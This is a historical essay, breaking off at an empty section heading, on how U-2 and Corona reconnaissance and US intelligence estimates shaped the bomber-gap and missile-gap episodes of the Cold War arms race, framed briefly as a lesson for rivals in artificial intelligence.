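# Did intelligence collection slow or speed the Cold War arms race? The evidence and what it suggests for AI rivals

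## How can spying on a rival slow or speed an arms race?

The United States and the Soviet Union competed to build nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them from 1945 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. They began with atomic bombs and long-range bombers, and later added missile submarines, defences against incoming warheads, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could reach each other's homeland. The United States held a clear lead for at least the first twenty years, according to *The CIA and Arms Control* (2020), even though the Soviet Union tested an ICBM first, in August 1957. Throughout the competition, each government spied on the other's weapons on a scale never before seen in peacetime. Historians disagree about whether that spying led the two countries to build fewer weapons or more. Their disagreement is relevant to a newer idea that rivals in artificial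 intelligence could reassure each other by spying.

The organisers of a 2005 conference of intelligence historians in Oslo asked three scholars what difference intelligence had made to the Cold War. *Did intelligence matter in the Cold War?* (Herman, McDonald and Mastny, 2006) gives their three different answers. Michael Herman, who served in British signals intelligence from 1952 to 1987, concluded that wrong American estimates in the 1950s unsettled both sides' nuclear build-ups for a long time. He thought that better intelligence later left less room for exaggeration, so the West managed the race more realistically than it could have under complete Soviet secrecy. J. Kenneth McDonald, chief historian of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1981 to 1995, held that intelligence, above all from satellites, "stabilized and eventually ended the Cold War arms race". Vojtech Mastny,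 a historian of the Warsaw Pact, judged that Soviet intelligence made some outcomes a little better or worse but never changed the course of the conflict.

McDonald claims more than his evidence supports. He shows that satellites let the two governments check arms agreements, but that falls well short of ending the race, and he concedes that it is hard to trace how any one estimate influenced a particular decision. Mastny had little access to Soviet archives, and he was judging the whole Cold War, of which the number of weapons is only a part. Herman's answer, which separates the 1950s from the decades after, is the most useful starting point.

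### A closed country and an open one

The Soviets could learn a great deal about the United States from its budgets, congressional hearings and newspapers. The Soviet Union was so secretive that the West depended on intelligence for facts that most countries publish. President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which each side would inspect the other's military sites from the air, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused. Mastny thinks Khrushchev refused less because he wanted to cheat than because he feared what such openness would do to a closed society.

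The Soviet Union had plenty of intelligence, but its leaders had trouble believing it. According to Mastny, by the end of the 1940s Soviet agents inside Western governments could obtain almost any valuable secret. But Stalin's officers tended to report what he wanted to hear, and Herman adds that fear of Western deception often cancelled the value of what Soviet spies collected. Soviet leaders also wanted their intelligence services to supply facts and leave the interpretation to them.

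Geography favoured the West. Listening stations could pick up most Soviet military radio from hundreds of miles away but not from thousands, and the United States had allies all round the Soviet border, from Norway to Turkey to Japan. The Soviet Union had a large station in Cuba and otherwise made do with ships, aircraft and embassies.

What a government could learn about a rival depended on how it collected intelligence. Photographs came first from aircraft such as the U-2, which flew high over the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1960, and then from satellites, beginning with Corona, which returned film from 1960 to 1972. Photographs show things in the open, such as airfields, shipyards and missile sites, which analysts can count and, up to a point, measure. Analysts can learn much less from them about how well a weapon works or how good its crew is.

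Signals interception (Sigint) fills part of that gap. A missile on a test flight radios measurements back to its makers. British and American analysts who intercepted this telemetry could work out the missile's accuracy and the payload it could lift, and they built working models of weapons that no Westerner had seen.

Human spies can hand over documents and report what officials are thinking. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky of Soviet military intelligence gave Britain and the CIA details of the Soviet rocket programme before the Soviets caught and executed him. But spies cannot report a decision that nobody has made yet. Stalin assumed the United States would stay out when he approved the invasion of South Korea in 1950, and Mastny points out that even President Truman could not have predicted that it would intervene.

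### From information to estimate

Collection is the gathering of raw information, and an estimate is the judgment analysts make from it. Cold War analysts distinguished a rival's capabilities (what it could do) from its intentions (what it planned to do). Herman describes the threat as power multiplied by intentions. In practice, analysts used each factor to guess the other. They had to guess whether Moscow wanted supremacy, parity or something less in order to forecast its missile force, and they looked at the size of its forces to guess what it wanted.

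With so much uncertainty, American estimators leaned towards the worst case. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary. This reasoning is sound only if the rival does not change its plans in response to what it sees. Garthoff found that the estimators almost never allowed for the possibility that Soviet programmes were partly a response to American ones, and that their own estimates could increase the Soviet threat by leading Washington to buy more weapons.

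In what theorists call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. This can lead to an arms race, in which each side adds weapons at least partly because of what it thinks the other has or will have. Intelligence can affect the race by changing those beliefs.

The most important document in Washington was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of all the US intelligence agencies. According to *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996), from 1950 a Board of National Estimates drafted each one from the agencies' contributions. The Board usually had ten to fifteen senior members, many of them academics. Representatives of the agencies, typically majors and colonels or civilians of similar rank, then argued over the draft line by line. The Board looked for wording that everyone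 could accept. If it failed, the objecting agency stated its view in a footnote or, occasionally, in the text. The main text gave the judgment of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and was nominal head of the other agencies, so disagreeing with him meant dissenting from the estimate. In 1973 the director, William Colby, replaced the Board with specialist officers who involved the other agencies in drafting from the start.

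The footnotes to intelligence estimates, which recorded dissents, could be as important as the text. In February 1960 the CIA's position was that Moscow wanted enough ICBMs to deter an attack or to strike first in an emergency, but was not aiming for decisive superiority. Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that the Soviet Union was seeking enough superiority to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it as a world power. McDonald records that the Air Force repeated this dissent in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. Estimates of Soviet missiles also bore on how many American missiles Congress should buy, and Steury notes that a single fact could matter enormously to one service's budget while making little difference to national policy.

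### How intelligence acts on a race

Good intelligence can correct an exaggerated fear, but the correction may come too late to matter. In the late 1940s Western analysts counted about 175 Soviet divisions and assumed that all were active. About a decade later they realised that only a third were at full strength, another third were at partial strength, and the rest were little more than skeleton units. By then, Herman writes, the image of overwhelming Soviet superiority on land was firmly established.

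Accurate intelligence can also lead a government to spend more on weapons by confirming a justified fear. Britain strengthened its air defences after reports on new Soviet aircraft made the threat look worse. But such intelligence can also lead a government to drop a weapon. Britain cancelled a tank programme after intelligence suggested that the tank would do badly against its likely Soviet opponent.

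Arms limits depend on intelligence more directly. No government will cap its missiles if it cannot tell whether the other side is complying, and for most of the Cold War Moscow would not let inspectors in. The United States instead monitored compliance from outside with satellites and listening posts, which the treaties called "national technical means".

Intelligence collection can alarm the side being watched. A radar operator who sees an unknown aircraft cross the border cannot tell whether it carries a camera or a bomb. In a 2011 essay that Schaefer (2024) republished as *Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance*, Herman describes an intelligence version of the security dilemma, in which governments drew confidence from what they learned about their opponents but alarmed them by collecting it. He allows one exception, the verification of the strategic arms treaties, because both sides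 had agreed to be monitored and the monitoring reassured them without adding a threat.

Spying also helps with targeting. A photograph that lets an analyst count missile silos also shows where they are, and a planner with accurate enough missiles can aim at them. Strategists use the term counterforce for targeting a rival's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Photographs that show only a few missiles can therefore reassure an official who had feared hundreds, but also frighten the government that owns them.

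Finally, spies can speed an arms race by stealing technology. Soviet agents stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and Mastny accepts that this gave Stalin an atomic bomb sooner than his scientists would have managed alone. The theft advanced the Soviet weapons programme directly, rather than by changing either side's estimate of the other. The Soviets did most of the copying. Herman notes that Western services, whose governments expected to lead in technology, had no orders to obtain Soviet designs to copy.

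### The effect of not knowing

Some harm that might be blamed on spying came from a lack of it. The two best-known American scares of the period, the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", were fears of Soviet leads that did not exist, and both arose where the US had collected little intelligence. Garthoff attributes each to scarce information combined with bad assumptions. According to Herman, analysts then estimated what Soviet factories could produce if Moscow gave weapons priority, and governments treated this as what the factories would produce. In his account, worst-case forecasts on both sides helped bring about the buildups they predicted.

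Thin collection does not explain everything, however. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), drawing on the British historian Lawrence Freedman, puts more weight on analysts' assumptions. Where evidence on Soviet missile production ran out, American analysts based their estimates on what American industry could have done. More photographs would have left less to assume, but photographs alone would not have corrected the habit of judging Soviet production by American capacity.

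Knowledge itself may also have done some harm. In the 1950s Western experts reasonably expected never to have more than a vague idea of how Soviet missiles performed. By the 1970s they had figures for accuracy and payload, which let them calculate how many American missiles might survive a Soviet first strike. That calculation dominated American strategic debate for years. Herman thinks it arguable that the American drive to avoid falling behind might have developed differently without those figures. He doesn't say in which direction, and there is no way to test the idea.

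### Tracing an effect

To say that intelligence slowed or sped the race in a given episode, one has to follow a chain of four links:

1. What did one side collect?
2. How did its estimate of the rival change?
3. Did it then change a decision about weapons?
4. How did the rival respond?

Declassified estimates make the first two fairly easy to follow on the American side. The third is harder because weapons programmes have many causes. By the time an estimate arrived, the armed services, manufacturers and members of Congress had usually invested in a programme already, and in Herman's words it "took a lot of intelligence to deflect them from their course". Senior officials in Washington could generally find an assessment to suit them. *US Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat*, by Freedman, describes a school of thought from the 1970s that explained policy as bargaining between vested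 interests, with almost no role for independent experts. The public record is also incomplete. When the CIA released almost 900 analytic documents for a conference in 2001, it withheld the daily reports it wrote for the president and his closest advisers, which may have influenced them more than any formal estimate.

People who worked in intelligence tend to be confident that it slowed the arms race. The CIA's *Introduction and Overview of the Conference Papers* quotes James Noren and Noel Firth, who argued that without the agency's figures for Soviet military spending, American defence budgets would have been "much higher". In a foreword to Steury's volume, Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, wrote that monitoring made the competition "more restrained and cheaper than it might have been". They may be right, but Noren spent much of the Cold War analysing the Soviet economy for the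 CIA, Oliver was writing for the agency, and both claims depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the intelligence.

The fourth link is the weakest, because it requires knowing why Moscow built what it built, and the Soviet archives were still closed to outsiders when the Oslo papers appeared. Politicians and officials in Washington had argued over the question since the 1960s. Opponents of new American weapons said that each one provoked a Soviet answer. Supporters replied with the line of Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne, 2021) takes the supporters' side and was written in defence of current American nuclear programmes. Still, it does not deny that the two countries influenced each other, and some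 of its evidence comes from people with less of a stake in the argument. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense had asked for a full history of the competition, partly to test theories about its origins (Wainstein, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*). The Pentagon history that Ernest May and three co-authors completed in 1981 rejected the idea that either country built only in direct reaction to the other. It found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and no general rule that held up when the sequence of events was examined closely.

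In interviews for a 1995 Pentagon-sponsored study, former Soviet officials described an arms industry that kept its production lines running for its own reasons. The study concluded that Moscow responded to American advances in technology, but that industry, more than the high command, drove the number of weapons built. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded about the industrialists' role, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. If the interviewees were right, an American decision to build fewer missiles, even one based on good intelligence, might have had little effect on how many the Soviet Union built. A Soviet increase that followed an American one is therefore weak evidence by itself that Moscow was reacting. The evidence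 is strong only where a Soviet document or witness shows that the people who ordered the increase had the American one in mind.

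## Did the U-2 end the bomber gap, and did the United States build fewer bombers?

The bomber gap scare peaked in 1955 and 1956, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range jet bombers. CIA historians credit the U-2 with ending the scare and letting the White House turn down requests for more bombers. The declassified estimates support a weaker claim, that the photographs helped. The official forecasts took about two more years to come down, and by then the United States had sped up its own bomber programme in response to a forecast Soviet fleet that was never built.

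### How ten aircraft became a forecast of hundreds

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had no bomber that could strike most American cities and return. Its Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, and its newer jet, the Badger, could reach North America only on one-way missions, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Around May Day 1954, a large four-engined jet flew over Moscow. Western analysts called it the Type 37, and later the Bison. The Soviets showed only one, and the CIA's *Soviet 'Type 37' and 'Type 39' Jet Bombers* (1954) treated it as a prototype. That year U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959.

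A year later, during rehearsals for the 1955 May Day parade, Western observers saw as many as ten Bisons flying in formation. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper prepared for the National Security Council that April, records what the Air Force inferred from the sighting:

1. Ten aircraft in the air at once meant that at least seventeen existed, presumably because part of any fleet is always on the ground.
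2. If seventeen existed, series production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had assumed.
3. If production had begun then and kept rising, the Soviets would have built 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when they would be turning out 13 a month.

The observers had counted correctly. Freedman, whom the CIA essay cites, thought those ten were probably all the Bisons in existence. The first step added seven aircraft that did not exist, and the later steps multiplied that error.

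At the Aviation Day display in July 1955, the Soviets appear to have flown the same ten Bisons past the reviewing stand several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least twenty, which by the usual arithmetic implied a total force of up to forty. Pedlow and Welzenbach (1992), in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*, explain that the aircraft circled out of sight between passes, and put the reported sightings that spring and summer at more than thirty. The Air Force had already begun raising its forecast in April, after a genuine sighting, although popular histories usually say the scare began with this trick.

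Moscow also unveiled the Bear, a turboprop bomber with a longer range, at the July show. The following March, the agencies assessed both aircraft in NIE 11-56, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956). They believed that about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were in service in January 1956, and they forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

The estimators had little evidence for this tenfold growth and admitted that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the Soviet force "with a confidence that satisfies us". Parades were among the few occasions when Westerners could see Soviet aircraft. The Air Force had just tried sending 516 camera balloons across the Soviet Union, but only 34 brought back useful photographs. So the estimators reasoned from what they thought Soviet leaders would need. They expected Moscow to feel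 obliged to strengthen its ability to hit American nuclear forces. It would not have enough good missiles to do this before 1959, so they concluded that it would have to rely on bombers and would make a substantial effort to build them. Each step was plausible, but none was based on seeing a factory produce bombers at the required rate.

### What the U-2 photographed

In June 1956, President Eisenhower approved U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, his most important reason was the urgent need to check claims about Soviet long-range bombers and missiles. The first flight, on 4 July, went to the Leningrad shipyards by a route that crossed several major military airfields, so that analysts could count the Bison bombers there. The next day's flight photographed the Fili factory in Moscow, which was building the Bison, and Ramenskoye, where the Soviets tested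 it. Three more flights followed on 9 and 10 July, though a broken camera shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. A Soviet protest then led Eisenhower to stop the flights.

The CIA's photo interpreters worked until the end of August on the film from the July missions, which had covered nine long-range bomber bases. They found no Bisons at any of them. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography.

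The CIA history is more reliable than some popular accounts, which say that a U-2 photographed about 30 Bisons at a single airfield and that analysts, not realising this was the whole fleet, concluded there must be many more elsewhere. Pedlow and Welzenbach had full access to the agency's records, used the files of the individual missions, and interviewed two of the men who had run the photo interpretation. The estimates also fit their account better. The official estimate of Bisons in service was 40 in both January and October 1956, so nobody seems to have raised it after seeing the film.

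The U-2 flights found no Bisons at nine bases, but this did not prove that the Soviet Union had none. In March 1956 the agencies had counted about 25 home bases for Soviet long-range bombers, so the flights had covered little more than a third of them. Forty Bisons could easily have been at the others, though a hundred would have been harder to miss. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the Air Force had claimed almost a hundred, well above the 40 in the agreed estimate, which the head of Air Force intelligence had accepted. The photographs therefore weakened the Air Force's claim more than the official estimate.

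### Two years to lower the forecast

In November 1956 the CIA began giving out new Bison production figures based on the photographs. Pedlow and Welzenbach treat this as the end of the controversy on the evidence, though not yet in public. But in January 1957, six months after the flights, the agencies raised their forecast. SNIE 11-6-57, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957), predicted 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960, although the agencies believed that only 40 Bisons and 35 Bears were then in service.

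They pointed to a rise in Soviet bomber regiments from 48 to 61 in nine months, the replacement of old types by newer ones, and signs that the Soviets were learning to refuel bombers in flight. They conceded that Moscow would have to devote more of its aircraft industry to heavy bombers.

The head of Army intelligence dissented in a footnote. He wrote that the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to get from 40 to 500 by mid-1960, but the evidence showed that the rate had been roughly constant for some time at two or three a month. At that rate they would have about 180. He wanted the estimate to give a range of 180 to 500 rather than only the higher figure. He also suspected that some of the new regiments were meant for tankers. Intelligence officers from the State Department, the Navy and the Joint Staff joined him in warning that Moscow might put less effort into heavy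 bombers than the forecast assumed.

The photographs may have had so little effect on the forecast because it was based on a theory of what Soviet leaders would need, and photographs of empty airfields in 1956 could not show how many bombers the Soviets would have in 1960. Secrecy probably contributed too. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, the CIA's Office of Security considered U-2 information too sensitive for the agency's publications and cleared so few people to see it that many analysts worked without it.

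By May 1957 the CIA's estimators had their own doubts. They had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by the middle of that year, but now thought the Soviets had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), they agreed that the shortfall called into question the forecast of 800 bombers, but they put off changing it. They expected better evidence within months, did not want to revise one part of the military estimate without the rest, and described the subject as "critical and contentious". Their figures came from observed deliveries of bombers to Soviet units. The estimators did not mention aerial photographs, although security rules might have prevented this.

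The agencies finally lowered the forecast that November, in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), and lowered it much further in 1958. The president's son, who worked on the White House staff, compared the two estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The last two rows below use his figures, which include tankers.

| Estimate | Soviet heavy bombers at the time | Forecast |
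|---|---|---|
| March 1956 | about 75 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| January 1957 | about 75 | 800 by mid-1960 |
| November 1957 | 90–150 | 400–600 in 1960 |
| 1958 | 100–125 | 100–200 in 1960 |

The agencies lowered the figures, but they disagreed about them. In November 1957 the Army and the Joint Staff still thought them too high, and the Navy preferred the bottom of the range. The Air Force wanted them to cover only bombers, which would have meant a larger force once tankers were added.

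In 1958 the agencies explained the drop by suggesting that Moscow had decided within the previous year or so not to build up quickly with its existing models. But according to the CIA essay, written with hindsight, the Soviets never had the interest in heavy bombers that the West assumed. By early 1959 most of the agencies believed that Bison production had fallen to about one a month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, while the Air Force still thought it was two.

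McDonald, the former CIA historian, writes that the Soviet Union never deployed more than 150 heavy bombers, while the Air Force had estimated 700 to 800. A revised CIA estimate, which included tankers, put the total for mid-1962 at 170 to 200, roughly consistent with his figure. Even 200 would have been a quarter of what the agencies had predicted in January 1957.

### What happened to the American programme

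The scare affected American production well before the U-2 flew. A few weeks after the sightings in the spring of 1955, the Air Force Secretary, Harold Talbott, announced that the schedule for the B-52, the new American heavy jet bomber, would speed up by 35 per cent. TIME reported that this would give the country eleven heavy bomber groups, or 500 aircraft, by 1958 instead of 1959. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told senators early in 1956 that Bisons already outnumbered B-52s. In April 1956 a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a Democrat and a critic of the administration, opened an inquiry into American airpower. It heard 100 witnesses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee’s Airpower Findings*.

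Congress then voted more money for bombers. Eisenhower had asked for $34.9 billion for defence, and Senate Democrats wanted to add $1.16 billion for the Air Force. Republicans offered $500 million as a compromise. The Senate opened its debate on 21 June 1956, the day the president's staff secretary passed on Eisenhower's approval for U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. The vote was over by mid-July. The Press (1956), a New Zealand newspaper, quoted a complaint from *The Times* that Congress was giving more to bombers and less to foreign aid, although the bombers depended on overseas bases that foreign aid helped to secure. Congress voted before the interpreters had finished with the U-2 film, so the photographs came too late to change the result.

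The White House was better able to use the evidence. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that the photographs enabled it to deny Air Force requests for additional B-52s to "catch up" with the Soviets. They cite an internal history of the CIA's photo interpretation centre, but do not give a date or number of aircraft for any refused request.

Some evidence supports their claim. Congress added $900 million, but the Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, declined to spend it as intended. A newspaper columnist, whose article is in the CIA's files, complained that Wilson was defying Congress by mixing money appropriated for B-52s into the general Air Force budget. Wilson had raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20 before the Symington hearings, but in 1957 he cut it to 15. According to TIME's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, he said that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. Wilson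 left office that October, so he made the cut before the agencies formally lowered their forecast. This is the clearest case in the episode of a lower opinion of Soviet strength slowing the American programme.

It is still hard to say how much of this the U-2 caused. Wilson gave TIME other reasons for the cut. Boeing was testing an improved B-52, and a slower schedule would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model. A new bomber, the B-58, was also doing well in tests. Wilson also cut the goal for jet tankers from 20 a month to 15, even though the Air Force was badly short of them. A lower estimate of Soviet bombers does little to explain that cut.

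The administration wanted to hold spending down even before it saw any photographs. On 21 June 1956, before any U-2 had crossed the Soviet border, Wilson called the Senate's effort to add money "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52 (Papers Past's *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*). Eisenhower thought such threats were inflated and that avoiding budget deficits mattered more, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012). The photographs probably made both men more confident in a decision they were already inclined to make.

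The United States still built many bombers. Boeing delivered 744 B-52s, the last of them in 1962. That total includes aircraft for testing, training and replacement, so it is not directly comparable with the 500 that Talbott had promised for operational groups, but it does not suggest that the programme was cut short. American manufacturers also built about 2,000 B-47s, medium jet bombers that needed overseas bases or refuelling to reach the Soviet Union. If the U-2 saved money, it did so by preventing an even larger fleet.

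Much of that fleet was not a response to the bomber gap. The B-47 had entered service by 1953, a year before anyone in the West saw a Bison. The Air Force needed the B-52 to replace the propeller-driven B-36, which still made up nearly all of its intercontinental force in 1956. Only one wing of B-52s was operational that year. The Air Force had also adopted a goal of 137 wings of aircraft before the 1955 sightings. When the total began to fall towards 110, officials argued partly about whether new weapons could replace existing ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We’re Heading for A 110-Wing Air Force* objected that weapons still in development would be useless if war came first. The Soviet threat was part of that argument, but officials would have had it however many Bisons there were.

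### Evidence that Congress could not see

Secrecy did the most to limit the calming effect of the photographs. In February 1956 Dulles told two senators, Leverett Saltonstall and Richard Russell, about the U-2, and he later told two members of the House, John Taber and Clarence Cannon. Pedlow and Welzenbach found that official knowledge of the aircraft in Congress stayed within this small group for four years, until the Soviets shot one down. After the Soviet protest in July 1956, Eisenhower ordered that nobody mention the project outside the executive branch.

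The people who most needed reassurance therefore did not get it. When the CIA produced its lower Bison figures in November 1956, it could not say where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to win money, and others that the White House had ordered lower ones to avoid spending it. Both suspicions were reasonable for anyone who did not know the U-2 existed. At least one senator on Symington's five-member subcommittee, Saltonstall, knew about the aircraft, but he could not discuss it with his colleagues while they questioned witnesses about Soviet bombers.

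Eisenhower kept the flights secret because he worried that Americans would be shocked to learn that their government was violating international law, and because publicity would have made it harder to resume them. But the secrecy meant that the photographs could influence only a few officials, most of whom already doubted the bomber gap. Symington and his allies went on arguing from the published estimates and from what the Air Force told them.

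### The Soviet side

The American build-up does not seem to have led Moscow to build more heavy bombers. The CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* estimated that production of the Bear had stopped by late 1956 or early 1957, after only 50 or 60 aircraft, while B-52 production was rising. The CIA essay says that the Soviets apparently never regarded the Bison as satisfactory, built fewer than 100, and had decided by the late 1950s to concentrate on ICBMs. There is also no sign that Wilson's slower schedule persuaded them to hold back, since they had already stopped making the Bear at about the time he ordered the slowdown. The large American lead in bombers may have made missiles more attractive to Khrushchev, but American estimates of Soviet aircraft cannot show what he was thinking.

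## How did Corona change the estimates behind the missile gap?

Between June and September 1961, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers from 50 to 100 down to 10 to 25, mainly because of photographs from Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite. The photographs showed a few missile sites and large areas with none. Until then, most of the agencies had assumed they were missing most of the Soviet force. After that summer, only the Air Force still argued that the force was much larger.

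### Sputnik and the forecast of 500 missiles

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM, which Western analysts later called the SS-6. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These launches proved that Soviet engineers could build a very large rocket, but left unclear how many their government meant to deploy.

U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated the Soviet ICBM force. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints two accounts of what followed, a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan and an internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. According to Kaplan, the agencies forecast in November 1957 that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they rushed. The United States expected to have 65 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, in 1961.

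Kaplan thinks the number came from the bomber gap. He writes that when the 500 or so predicted bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles. His account is a little too neat, because the agencies were still forecasting hundreds of heavy bombers that November. But Sputnik did let analysts keep reasoning from what they thought Moscow needed, just as the evidence on bombers was starting to undermine that approach.

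On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts had found little new evidence about Soviet ICBMs that winter, but in a paper that June they accepted his claim as fact.

### Tests, factories and missing launch sites

Analysts knew most about the test flights. Radar in Turkey and intercepted telemetry let them count launches and work out a missile's size and performance. By August 1958 they had counted six ICBM firings. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, went with Senator Symington to see Allen Dulles and insisted that the CIA must have missed some. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for service, so six were far too few for a country expected to deploy 100 missiles soon. An interagency committee looked for missed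 tests and found none, and over the next few months Dulles's staff concluded that the forecast was wrong.

In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel of missile experts that included Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 30 to 40 Soviet missile tests by then, but there had been 25. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The panel still had no doubt that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6, because they kept testing it and there was no sign of a successor.

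The analysts also estimated production from factory capacity, because they never identified the plant that made the missiles. In a technical annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they estimated that one large factory could produce 10 to 15 ICBMs a month after a build-up of about 18 months. That would give 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961, with 125 to 200 left for military use after tests and space launches. They had used similar reasoning for NIE 11-8-59, which the agencies approved in February 1960. The low figures in that estimate were based on one factory and the high figures on two.

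NIE 11-8-59 was the first estimate to measure Soviet strength mainly by the number of missiles on launchers. But the only launch site anyone had found was the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and he could find no trace of such an effort. Air Force intelligence replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, gave briefings on missiles they said the Soviets had hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

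Neither side could prove its case. By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed only Tyuratam, rated four others as possible, and dismissed or doubted most of the rest. But U-2 flights since January 1959 had covered only 13.6 per cent of the Soviet land suitable for long-range missiles and about 11.5 per cent of the railway network, according to a July 1960 report (reprinted in CIA 1995). Western travellers had ridden along about 35 per cent of the network, but the analysts assumed they had observed only a fifth of what they passed.

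The August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes and no agreed figure. Dulles thought the Soviets would have 400 ICBMs by mid-1963, the Air Force said 700, and the Army and Navy said 200.

By June 1961, most of the agencies believed they had reasonably good evidence for two to four working launch complexes outside the test range. They thought a typical complex had four or six launchers, which implied 8 to 24 in total. Yet they estimated 50 to 100 launchers, which would have needed 10 to 15 complexes, so most of the estimated force was an allowance for sites that nobody had found. In the main text of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they explained that the estimate rested largely on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgment about how much they had probably missed.

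The table gives the number of ICBM launchers that each group believed the Soviets had or would have.

| Estimate | View | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59 (February 1960) | Main text | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| | Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| NIE 11-8-61 (June 1961) | Main text | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | – | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
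| | Army and Navy | – | no more than a few | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| | Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| NIE 11-8/1-61 (September 1961) | Main text | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | – | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Later CIA count | | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The last row comes from Parkinson and Potter, who drew on the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s. By that count, the February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high.

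The Army and Navy correctly estimated the size of the Soviet missile force in mid-1961, although they had the same evidence as everyone else. Kaplan points out that they had a motive to estimate low, since they competed with the Air Force for money and a small Soviet force weakened the Air Force's case for more missiles. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously.

### How Corona worked

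The CIA and the Air Force ran Corona jointly. They launched each satellite south from California on a Thor rocket, into an orbit that passed near the poles. As the Earth turned, the satellite crossed a different strip of the Soviet Union on each pass. Its camera swept from side to side across the line of flight and wound the exposed film into a capsule. The ground went by at about five miles a second, so the camera had to compensate for the motion to keep the pictures from smearing.

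Getting the film back was the hardest part. At the end of the mission, the satellite tilted downwards and released a capsule containing the film. A small rocket slowed the capsule until it fell out of orbit, a parachute opened, and an aircraft trailing a hook tried to catch the parachute near Hawaii. If the aircraft missed, the capsule floated in the sea for a ship or helicopter to collect. After a few days, a plug of compressed salt dissolved and let the capsule sink so that nobody else could pick it up.

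The Air Force publicly called the satellites Discoverer and described them as scientific experiments. Between February 1959 and June 1960 it launched twelve, eight of them with cameras, and recovered no film. According to Kenneth Greer, whose internal history is in the CIA collection, some satellites never reached orbit. In others, the film tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the camera, until Eastman Kodak switched to a tougher polyester film. One capsule's rocket pushed it into a higher orbit instead of bringing it down.

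Corona's first successful camera mission launched on 18 August 1960, and an Air Force crew caught the capsule the next day. Its 20 pounds of film covered more than a million square miles of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, a larger area than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union had photographed in four years.

Corona's pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's. Interpreters could make out objects about 20 to 30 feet across, which was enough to find 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites but less useful for identifying the equipment at a site. Corona covered a very wide area, though, while the U-2 had photographed only a few places. The CIA needed that coverage more than sharp detail to find out whether the Soviets had hidden hundreds of missiles in an enormous country.

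### From photographs to a count

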